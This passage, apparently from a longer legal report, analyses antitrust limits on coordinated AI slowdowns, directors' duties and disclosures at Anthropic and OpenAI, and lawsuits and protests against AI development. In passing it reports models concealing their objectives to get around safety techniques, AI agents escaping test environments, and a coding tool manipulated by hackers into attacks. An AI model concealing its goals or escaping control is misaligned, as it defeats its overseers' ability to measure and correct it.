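Lawyers who disagree about whether rivals may jointly slow down mostly agree that they may test safety together. According to Legal 500, the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint testing lawful. Evan Miller of the firm argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, and Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, also say that companies need no exemption to work together on safety.

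Companies can still abuse a common test. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote a fire-safety code and vote at its annual meeting to keep plastic conduit out of the code. They won by four votes, but the Supreme Court held that the Noerr-Pennington doctrine did not protect them from antitrust liability. A leading AI company might similarly push for a test that its own models pass easily. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* warns that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when its competitors can release their models. Independent evaluators and published criteria would make such abuse harder.

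A common release threshold is riskier because the companies give up control over when they sell. In Holland & Knight's example, a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities by itself at a certain success rate would have to pass alignment checks before release. Developers could safely agree on how to measure that rate. If they also promise one another not to release a model above the threshold, they are limiting what customers can buy. The risk is lower if each company separately decides to respect the threshold and nobody punishes a company that doesn't. Jakub Pachocki's perplexity proposal would go further by limiting how capable a model could become even inside the laboratory.

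An agreed halt to training is the form of cooperation with the most antitrust risk. According to Legal 500's summary, Vinson & Elkins thinks joint tests are lawful but calls the rule of reason a fragile basis for an agreement to slow innovation. The firm reasons that a deal between rivals to produce less is close to the core of what antitrust law forbids. Bedoya's and Kanter's remarks about cooperation on safety don't conflict with that, since neither was defending a halt.

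*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes how such a halt might work. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would study the danger, add safeguards and resume only when the risk was acceptable.

Alaga and Schuett consider four versions of the scheme. In the first, developers take part voluntarily and face public pressure to pause. In the second, they sign an agreement, and in the third, they agree to pause if a shared auditor finds that any of their models has failed. The fourth makes the scheme a legal requirement.

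A legal requirement to slow down avoids the antitrust problem almost completely, while a signed agreement between rival companies raises it directly. Using a shared auditor doesn't remove the problem, because the companies would still have agreed to stop when the auditor told them to. Slowing down voluntarily without an agreement also carries some risk. If four companies received the same warning and stopped training in the same week, a plaintiff would argue that they had agreed to stop.

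### The European test

European law also restricts agreements to slow down, but it gives companies a clearer way to justify them. Article 101(1) of the EU treaty prohibits anticompetitive agreements, including those that limit "technical development". In 2021, the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel.

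Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions. It must improve production or promote technical or economic progress, and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. It must not contain restrictions that aren't needed to achieve that benefit, or eliminate competition in a large part of the market. In 2000, the Commission used this exemption to let washing machine makers agree to stop selling their least energy-efficient models. It took into account how society as a whole would benefit from less pollution.

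An American judge would be much less willing to count such a benefit. Developers seeking the exemption would argue that everyone gains from a lower risk of extinction, including the customers who have to wait for better models. But they would have to prove that their slowdown lowered the risk, and the surveys of experts are weak evidence for that. They would also have to show that enough competition remained, which would be difficult if all the leading companies took part.

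### Routes that the law allows

American companies can ask the antitrust agencies what they may do, but the answers offer limited protection. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They asked for comments on new ones in early 2026 and had not issued them by July, according to AI Central. A company can also ask the Justice Department to state in a letter whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so the four subscribers could have sued even if the companies had obtained one.

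Holland & Knight points out that an existing law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, also gives only partial protection. It guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits the partners' liability to single damages if they register their project. But the Act generally doesn't cover an agreement that restricts what the partners may research outside the project, as a slowdown agreement would.

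Encouragement from officials doesn't make an agreement legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies said that government employees had known and approved of their plan to raise petrol prices. The Supreme Court ruled that only the procedure set by Congress could have given them immunity. So the state lawmakers who in September 2026 urged the labs to coordinate can't protect them from a lawsuit. The White House accord can't either, although it contains no limit on speed and is unlikely to cause antitrust trouble. Legal 500 points out the paradox that Trump asked the companies to regulate themselves together but gave them no immunity for doing so.

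The president has one way to offer rival companies antitrust protection. Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies if it finds a possible threat to national defence. Officials supervise the meetings, and the attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. Companies that follow the agreement then have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of masks and other medical equipment during the Covid pandemic.

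Nobody knows whether a court would accept it for a slowdown. The government has mostly used the Act to increase supplies, and a president would have to argue that national defence requires slower AI development. Trump has shown no interest in making that argument.

Congress could instead pass an antitrust exemption. In September, Amodei described a narrow one covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". To limit training together, companies would also need permission to make and enforce an agreement. Companies later approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out.

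Senator Josh Hawley had already told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. He feared that they would collude and stifle competition, and an earlier exemption gives that fear some basis. From the 1990s until 2022, Congress let universities agree on how to calculate students' financial aid if they ignored every applicant's wealth when deciding whom to admit. Former students sued 17 universities in 2022, accusing them of favouring rich applicants while using the exemption to keep aid low. By early 2024, ten of the universities had agreed to pay a total of $284 million, without admitting wrongdoing.

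A careful exemption for AI would let officials attend the meetings, require the companies to publish their agreements, forbid discussion of prices, and expire after a year or two. These conditions would make a hidden cartel less likely, but they wouldn't stop the leading companies from choosing limits that suited them, which is what Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting.

A law that slows every developer would be simpler. If Congress required the 60- to 90-day waiting period that Amodei proposed in November, companies that obeyed would not be making an agreement, and companies that preferred to race would have to wait too. But laws take time to pass, and Amodei suggested voluntary standards in September partly because he thought legislation was too slow to keep pace with AI.

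A company that doesn't want to wait for the government can slow down by itself. The *Buist* plaintiffs accept this, and it is the only plainly legal way to limit training today. The company can also publish its reasons, which may convince its rivals.

A company should be careful about making its decision to slow down depend on its rivals' decisions. In 2004, the chief executive of Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, told investors that it would stop cutting prices if its only competitor did the same. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, although the competitor had not accepted, and Valassis settled in 2006. A promise to slow down only if every rival does, like the one Anthropic once made, could attract the same complaint. Anthropic's November delay carries much less antitrust risk because it doesn't depend on anyone else, but the company's directors may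 have to explain to shareholders why they gave up part of its lead.

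## May directors slow their own company, and what must they tell investors?

Shareholders will seldom win a lawsuit against directors who delay a profitable product for safety reasons. Anthropic is a Delaware company, as is OpenAI's main business, and Delaware judges leave most business decisions to the board. Directors take a greater legal risk if they ignore a danger or hide it from investors.

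### The business judgment rule

Directors owe their company a duty of care, which means informing themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting the company's interests before their own. Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes that directors met both duties and acted in good faith. A shareholder has to rebut that presumption before the judge will consider whether the decision was wise.

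In 1968 a shareholder of the Chicago Cubs lost a lawsuit in Illinois over the team president's refusal to install lights for night games. The team was losing money, and every other major-league baseball team played at night. According to the shareholder, the president thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the effect on the neighbourhood. The judges dismissed the case because the shareholder had not shown fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. Delaware judges are similarly deferential to directors.

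Courts are less deferential when directors of an ordinary company openly give up on profit. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the two men who controlled the classified-advertising site craigslist wanted to keep running it largely as a community service, and adopted a plan to stop eBay, a minority shareholder, from ever changing that. The judge struck down the plan because directors of a for-profit company may not commit it to a purpose that rules out maximising its value for shareholders. An ordinary AI company's board therefore has to connect caution with long-term value. That is easy for a short delay, since a disaster would bring lawsuits and drive customers away, but much harder for an indefinite halt.

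### The duty to balance

Directors of public benefit corporations have more freedom to slow their company. Anthropic is one such corporation, and in its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its share sale, it tells investors that its board must balance their financial interests against the company's stated purpose and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. That purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

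Under the Delaware statute, directors meet this duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve of it. The duty permits a slowdown but rarely requires one, so a shareholder who thinks Anthropic is too cautious or too reckless would find it hard to show that the directors breached it.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, even though an extinction would materially affect everyone. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* gives Anthropic an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, a 2% stake would be worth $30 billion. The $2 million threshold for a listed company would be about 0.00013% of Anthropic, so thousands of investors could probably qualify.

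### Suing over a delayed model

Suppose Anthropic's board holds back a finished model for six weeks because testers can't rule out that it would escape their control. The company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, or about $7.75 billion every six weeks. If the delay costs a tenth of that, the company loses about $775 million.

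A shareholder who sued would need evidence that the directors were careless, conflicted or dishonest. The directors could produce minutes showing that they had read the test results, estimated the cost and discussed alternatives. If they owned shares, the delay would have cost them money too. The judge would be examining how they decided, so they would not have to prove that the model was dangerous or defend any estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The same safety argument is therefore far more useful to one company's directors than to rivals defending an antitrust suit.

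The business judgment rule does not protect directors who barely looked into the matter. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement. Delaware now lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do, but the exemption cannot cover disloyalty. The rule also would not protect directors who announced a safety delay to push the share price down and then bought shares cheaply, or who delayed a model to help a rival they had invested in.

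Directors can also be liable for failing to slow down. They must make a good-faith effort to monitor serious dangers in the business. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, shareholders alleged that the directors had no system for overseeing aircraft safety. A Delaware judge let the case proceed in 2021, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it, with no admission of wrongdoing. Such claims rarely get that far, but a board that received repeated reports of AI agents escaping their test environments and never discussed them would face more legal risk than a board that stopped work.

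### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had even more legal freedom in 2023 than Anthropic's do now. They ran a nonprofit that controlled the business, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI had warned investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

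The evidence that the board fired Altman to slow OpenAI down is weak, though people often describe the firing that way. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Murati, wrote at the time that the board had not acted over a specific disagreement about safety. The new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because they were concerned about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that they were entitled to remove him, though his conduct did not require it. OpenAI commissioned the review and never released the full report, so the summary carries less weight than an independent finding would. No court has ruled on why the board fired Altman, since the jury in Musk's case decided only that he had sued too late.

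Witnesses in that case have since testified under oath. Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He testified that much of his evidence came from Murati. Former directors testified at the 2026 trial that Altman had misled them, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Sworn testimony is stronger evidence than a leak because lying under oath is a crime, but these are still accusations from people on one side of the dispute.

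In a 2024 podcast interview, not under oath, Toner said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. If so, the directors could have been unable to judge whether the company's safeguards worked, even if they had no complaint about its speed. That would fit both their stated reason for removing Altman and WilmerHale's conclusion, and it is probably the best account of how far safety was involved.

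The board lost because it could dismiss Altman but could not run OpenAI without its staff. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Sutskever himself signed their letter demanding that the board resign. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and his removal also put their money at risk because they expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors might have kept more employees on their side by explaining the decision in detail.

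Harvard law professor Jesse Fried, who wrote a paper on such arrangements with Idan Reiter, told Gioino that the directors had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission". Altman is still in charge, the directors who worried most about safety are gone, and prominent safety researchers have left. Fried may be right that OpenAI became less safe, but nobody knows how it would have developed if the board had not fired Altman. Fried also assumes that the firing was a safety measure, which WilmerHale's summary contradicts.

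### Who can order a stop?

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

OpenAI's own leaders would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and no outsider clearly has the power to enforce the promise. Carrying it out could also require an agreement with a competitor, which carries antitrust risk. A similar deal came up during the weekend of the 2023 crisis, when, according to Sutskever's testimony, the board discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea, and the talks ended without a deal.

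OpenAI made more enforceable commitments in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the change on certain conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, which is a stricter duty than Anthropic's directors have. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

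A power over releases does not obviously extend to training or internal use, where the Hugging Face attack began. Fried also doubts that its holders would use it, because Altman selected the current board and nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. He told Gioino that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax the terms if its structure hindered a stock-market listing. Both attorneys general would still have to agree, whereas OpenAI could abandon the charter's promise on its own.

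Anthropic's directors answer partly to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial interest in the company. The company's outside lawyers explained the design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trustees can elect and remove a majority of the board, but they can't dismiss CEO Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. To stop a training run, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen to order the stop, or replace them with directors who would.

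The trustees have been slow to use even this power. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), they could fill four of the seven board seats in early October 2026, but one of the four was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trustees and three others, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. As chief executive, Dario Amodei could break a tie, so the Trust's directors could not have outvoted him in a dispute.

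When Fried and Reiter studied the arrangement, a large enough majority of investors could also overrule the trustees by ending the Trust. Fried called this power a "kill switch". He considers it an advantage because trustees who know they can lose their power won't push investors too far. As a warning, he cites Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors stopped its sales in Israeli-occupied territory in 2021 against the wishes of its owner, Unilever. Unilever could not remove them and suffered boycotts and divestment. It then gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream there, which the directors had tried to prevent.

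People who want the Trust to prevent a catastrophe see the same switch as its main weakness. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the listing, complained that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Public shareholders now have little say, because the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Anthropic's employees have a special class of shares that lets them vote on certain matters, whereas OpenAI's employees defeated their board by threatening to leave.

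### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public must publish a prospectus describing its business and the main risks it faces. Anthropic published its draft prospectus on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Eleven days later, the company announced a delay to its next flagship model.

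Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's draft, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and admits that people inside the company share this concern. It also warns that some models have become better at getting around safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

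Companies list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the length of the list proves little. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic played the danger down, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. But the admission about measurement is hard to dismiss as routine, because the case for releasing a model depends heavily on such measurements and Anthropic has told investors that they may get worse.

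Anthropic also warned investors that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even when that hurt near-term shareholder value, and it disclosed that it had decided to postpone a pre-training run. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic won't slow frontier development alone. By his account, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. In November, Anthropic postponed the training run by at least six weeks and said it would also wait 14 days before using each new model for research on more capable ones. The 14-day wait works slightly against the plan, but it is probably too short for an investor to call the filing misleading.

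Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). Investors may have thought the delay would make a costly accident less likely, or that waiting six weeks would cost the company little.

### Overstated safety and concealed danger

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a prospectus misstates an important fact or omits one needed to keep the prospectus from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If shares sold for $100 are worth $80 when an investor sues, the investor can claim up to $20 a share, minus any part of the fall that the company can show had another cause. For later statements, such as an essay by the chief executive, investors usually rely on Rule 10b-5, an anti-fraud rule that requires them to prove that the speaker intended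 to deceive or was reckless.

A company can overstate its safety by saying that it ran tests it did not run, or that its controls worked when they did not. Boeing again provides a precedent. After the first 737 MAX crash, it assured the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share sales, said Boeing already knew that one of the flight-control systems posed a safety problem. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

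Many statements about AI safety are opinions, which are harder to challenge in court than statements of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts that undercut it. Amodei's belief that developers can build AI safely would probably be protected, unless Anthropic withheld test results that gave investors good reason to doubt it.

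A company can also conceal a danger by calling it a possibility after it has already happened. Google's parent, Alphabet, left its risk factors unchanged in 2018 although it had discovered a software fault that exposed users' private data. A federal appeals court let investors sue, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. Anthropic reduced the risk of misleading investors this way by describing a real case. It says Chinese state-sponsored hackers manipulated its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 targets, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

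This liability makes warnings in a prospectus somewhat better evidence of a company's views than warnings in an essay or an interview. The State of AI, a website, argues that talk of existential risk had long done Anthropic little harm and even helped its brand. In a prospectus, a warning can put off investors, and leaving one out can lead to a lawsuit. But a company faces little legal risk from warning of too much, so the filing is better evidence that Anthropic considers a catastrophe possible than of how likely it thinks one is.

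News outlets do not appear to have reported any investor lawsuit over the November delay. Anthropic had disclosed a postponement before it sold the shares, and their price rose when it announced the details, so an investor would struggle to show a loss. A claim would be stronger if Anthropic had privately planned a much longer halt when it sold the shares, and the price had fallen when it disclosed the plan.

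OpenAI was still preparing for an expected listing when Gioino wrote in June 2026. A company may first submit its prospectus confidentially, as Anthropic did, so the public may not see how OpenAI describes catastrophic risk until shortly before its public share sale. The anti-fraud rule already covers OpenAI's private share sales. Under either law, only investors can recover money, for losses on their shares, even if the company has also endangered people who own none.

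## Could a court halt AI development, or excuse people who obstruct it?

Someone who owns no shares in an AI company can still ask a judge to stop its work by arguing that the work may kill them. According to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, lawyers doubt such a lawsuit could succeed before a disaster. Members of the protest group Stop AI blocked OpenAI's doors instead, and one of them went to jail for it in August 2026.

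### Standing and injunctions

A plaintiff in federal court must have standing, which requires a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused, and that a court order would probably prevent or repair. Farmers challenged a federal plan to release reservoir water elsewhere because it could leave their river too salty for crops. ELR's *Central Delta Water Agency v. United States* explains that the judges let them sue before any crops had died because a "credible threat of harm" was enough. State courts set their own standing rules, and California's are looser.

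Courts have never settled how probable a harm must be before someone can sue over it. In 2006, a federal appeals court accepted a lifetime skin-cancer risk of about 1 in 200,000 as enough to sue in a case about an ozone-destroying pesticide. Three years later, the Supreme Court refused to infer an injury from the statistical likelihood that some of an environmental group's many members would visit affected forests. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, Mank (2011) examines what that ruling means for the pesticide case, and he has argued that courts should ask whether there is a "realistic threat" of harm.

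A 10% chance of extinction is 20,000 times larger than the 1 in 200,000 cancer risk. But scientists could base the cancer figure on measurements of ozone, radiation and disease, whereas a p(doom) is a personal judgement.

To stop the work before trial, the plaintiff would also need a preliminary injunction. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's sonar training off California because it could injure whales. The Supreme Court said plaintiffs must show that irreparable harm is likely, that they will probably win at trial, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the order is in the public interest. The lower courts had required only a possibility of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court ruled for the Navy, largely because the country needed trained crews. A government that feared losing an AI race to China could make a similar argument.

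Extinction is irreparable, but the plaintiff would also have to show that it is likely to happen before the trial ends. If the trial takes two years and the risk is 3% a year, the higher figure that OpenAI's lawyer attributed to Stuart Russell, the chance is about 6%. Few judges would call that likely, even though a sensible person might refuse to take the risk.

### The attempt to stop the Large Hadron Collider

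The closest precedent is a lawsuit over the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which physicists smash subatomic particles together. In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, acting without a lawyer, filed suit in federal court in Hawaii against CERN, the intergovernmental European laboratory that built the collider, and the American agencies that had helped pay for it. They said the collisions might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet" that would turn the planet into exotic matter. They also feared that a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole, might start a runaway reaction.

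No law set safety standards for colliders, so the plaintiffs relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires a study of the environmental effects of any "major Federal action". If they had won, they would have gotten only a pause while the government wrote the study. They also invoked Europe's precautionary principle, but Judge Helen Gillmor rejected that claim because the principle was not part of American law.

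The government submitted CERN's safety review, which found "no basis for any concerns" about new particles or forms of matter. The physicists mainly argued that cosmic rays had caused collisions at least as energetic for billions of years without destroying the Earth or much denser stars. Three physicists, including the Nobel laureates Sheldon Glashow and Frank Wilczek, also filed a brief. When Wagner later treated it as support for his side, they told the appeals court that he had misread it, according to the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which filed their appeal brief.

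Gillmor dismissed the case that September without deciding whether the collider was safe. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2008), she ruled that the collider was not a major federal action because the United States had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, about 9%, and had no vote on CERN's council. She therefore had no jurisdiction. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but that it belonged in the political process.

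According to a law-journal article by Ashley Tan, the government had also argued that Sancho's injury was not personal to him, since the collider would have to destroy the entire world to affect him. This argument is weak because the Supreme Court has allowed lawsuits over concrete injuries that many people share, and a person's death is no less concrete when everyone else dies too.

Wagner lost his appeal in August 2010, after the collider had been running at record energies for months. The Ninth Circuit decided *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) on standing, a question Gillmor had left open. The judges held that Wagner had alleged at most "potential adverse consequences", and that a speculative fear is not an injury. An order against the US government would not have helped him, because CERN controlled the collider and he had never properly served CERN with the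 lawsuit. The ruling is unpublished and doesn't bind later courts.

Opponents of the collider failed in Europe too. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint in 2010, holding that complainants must explain how a feared disaster could happen, however large it would be. That is a sensible response to Pascal's mugging, since without this requirement anyone could stop an experiment by imagining a bad enough result.

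### Johnson's analysis

The law professor Eric Johnson thinks courts should be willing to decide such cases on their merits. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) first asks whether a judge may forbid an activity merely because it is unreasonably dangerous. Judges rarely do, partly because safety regulations usually make it unnecessary and partly because a negligence claim requires that someone has already been harmed.

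His best counterexample is a 1946 case from Kentucky. A railway asked a court to stop a coal company from removing the underground pillars that supported a mountainside above its track. The trial judge refused, reasoning that a landslide would kill people only if it hit a train. The appeals court reversed the decision and wrote that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

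Taken literally, that sentence would forbid the railway too, since trains kill people. The danger was also much easier to assess than that of a black hole or a superintelligence, because engineers understand landslides and the trial judge had found that some slipping was probable. The phrase "at whatever odds" is hard to reconcile with *Winter* for orders before trial.

Johnson then shows how the usual legal tools fail. The *Daubert* criteria for expert evidence, which include testing and acceptance by other scientists, are little help. A test that confirmed the black-hole theory would destroy the Earth, and the physicists whose acceptance would count were judging the safety of their own experiment.

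Cost-benefit analysis works no better. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, tried it on an earlier collider on Long Island. He valued the loss from human extinction at $500 trillion in present value and put the chance of it at one in a million over ten years, for an expected loss of $500 million. Leaving extinction aside, the collider's benefits exceeded its costs by only $400 million, so by his estimate it was not worth running. Johnson replaced Posner's guesses about the value of research and of a human life with equally plausible ones and got a net benefit of $1.1 billion.

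Johnson would have the judge examine whether the people who say an activity is safe are relying on an unstable theory, have made mistakes, have failed to question what they were told or have something to gain. Everyone who wrote the two main papers on black holes at the collider had ties to CERN, and he compares this to a drug company whose own employees certify its drug. Lawyers could put people who vouch for an activity under oath and ask about any doubts they had kept to themselves.

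This approach would apply well to AI companies, because their outside evaluators still lack full access. But it can show only that an assurance deserves little trust, not how large the danger is. Johnson himself thought a black-hole disaster was very unlikely.

### Defendants who affirm the danger

CERN said there was nothing to fear, but several AI developers say there is. A plaintiff could use Altman's signature on the 2023 statement against OpenAI, and the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus against Anthropic. OpenAI would then find it harder to dismiss the fear as "speculative", a word The Decoder quotes from the company's motion against Russell. Its lawyers also couldn't point to billions of years of harmless natural experiments, as the physicists did.

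The companies' warnings are still weak proof of a likely and imminent harm. Saying that the world should reduce a risk doesn't show that the risk is probable or that it comes from a particular model. A defence lawyer would also quote Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who said that the risk from present models is low.

American courts have power over OpenAI and Anthropic that Gillmor lacked over CERN, but stopping one company could leave the plaintiff just as exposed to danger from its rivals. In the climate change case *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court accepted that an order can be worthwhile even if it reduces a danger without removing it. But the plaintiff in that case was a state, suing under a law Congress had passed.

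A company hacked by an escaped AI agent would have a better claim, because it would already have suffered an injury. If it showed that another hack was likely, it could seek an order to prevent one. The judge would probably require a more secure test environment rather than a halt to development.

### The necessity defence

The necessity defence excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm, as when someone breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. California's standard jury instruction requires the defendant to prove that each of six things is more likely true than not. The table applies them to a blockade of OpenAI's offices.

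| The defendant must prove that | A protester could argue | A prosecutor could answer |
|---|---|---|
| They acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm | Leading researchers warn of extinction | Nothing catastrophic was about to happen that day |
| They had no adequate legal alternative | Years of petitions have not stopped the companies | They could protest on the pavement or lobby lawmakers |
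| They did not create a greater danger | A locked door is trivial beside extinction | A chained door could trap people in a fire |
| They believed the act was necessary to prevent the harm | They were willing to go to jail | They wanted publicity and knew the chain wouldn't stop AI |
| A reasonable person would have believed it too | Many AI researchers share the fear | Few of them think a blockade would help |
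| They did not substantially contribute to the emergency | They don't build AI | Little |

A necessity defence can fail even if the protester is right about the risks of AI, because it requires the crime itself to be necessary. Eli Lifland's model suggests that postponing a training run by six weeks barely delays dangerous capabilities. If so, blocking a door would hardly delay them at all.

### The Stop AI prosecutions

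Stop AI wants a permanent worldwide ban on AI development. In September and October 2024, its members Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter blocked entrances and a road at OpenAI's offices. Stop AI said they would plead necessity because OpenAI "is building something that could kill everyone". KQED reported that police later arrested Reichstadter again for allegedly breaking an order to stay away from the company's premises.

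Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, was the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. On Saturday, 22 February 2025, she and other protesters sat outside OpenAI's front door after the group chained and padlocked it. The police offered to let them continue on the public pavement a few feet away. When they refused, officers cited them and cut the chain, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*.

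Kaufmyn's lawyer planned a necessity defence and subpoenaed Altman to testify about the danger. An investigator served him on stage at a San Francisco theatre in November 2025, but the court quashed the subpoena in December, as Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports. Kaufmyn hoped to reissue it if the judge allowed the defence. Russell, whom the judge in Musk's case had barred from discussing extinction, testified for Kaufmyn.

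The jury convicted Kaufmyn of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Her lawyer told Gazetteer SF that Judge Michael Begert dismissed the first "because of first amendment issues" (*Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). She received a 14-day sentence, of which she had to serve seven days, and was ordered to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She was due to begin serving it on 14 August 2026.

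According to IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity*, the jury rejected Russell's argument that she acted out of necessity. Public accounts don't make clear whether Begert instructed the jurors on that defence. If he did, they decided that she hadn't proved it. Otherwise, they could have believed everything she said and still had to convict her.

Judges in climate cases have sometimes allowed expert evidence and then refused to instruct the jury on necessity. In 2016, five activists who had blocked an oil train in Washington State called experts on climate change, but the judge wouldn't let the jury consider that defense because the activists had legal alternatives. The jurors acquitted them of obstructing the train and convicted them of trespass.

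A few climate protesters have had more success with the necessity defence. In 2018 a Boston judge relied on necessity to clear 13 people who had obstructed a gas pipeline, though prosecutors had already reduced the charges to civil infractions. The next year, a Washington appeals court overturned the conviction of Ken Ward, who had closed a valve on an oil pipeline, because the trial judge had not let him present the defence. Ward's act interrupted the flow of oil, so it was more closely connected to the harm he feared than blocking an AI company's office is to the risk of extinction. He could also point to measured warming, whereas an AI protester has to rely mostly on forecasts.

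A necessity defense may fail even when the danger is already killing people. Seven protesters stood trial in San Francisco in 2026 for blocking the Golden Gate Bridge over the war in Gaza. One testified that a "necessity principle" covered them because they meant to save lives, as KTVU's *Golden Gate Bridge protesters defend their actions during shutdown* reports. The jury returned guilty verdicts on some charges and deadlocked on the others, which ended in a mistrial, according to Mission Local (2026). The protesters could argue imminence much more easily than Kaufmyn, but blocking a bridge in California was a very indirect way to save people in Gaza.

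### Courts or legislatures?

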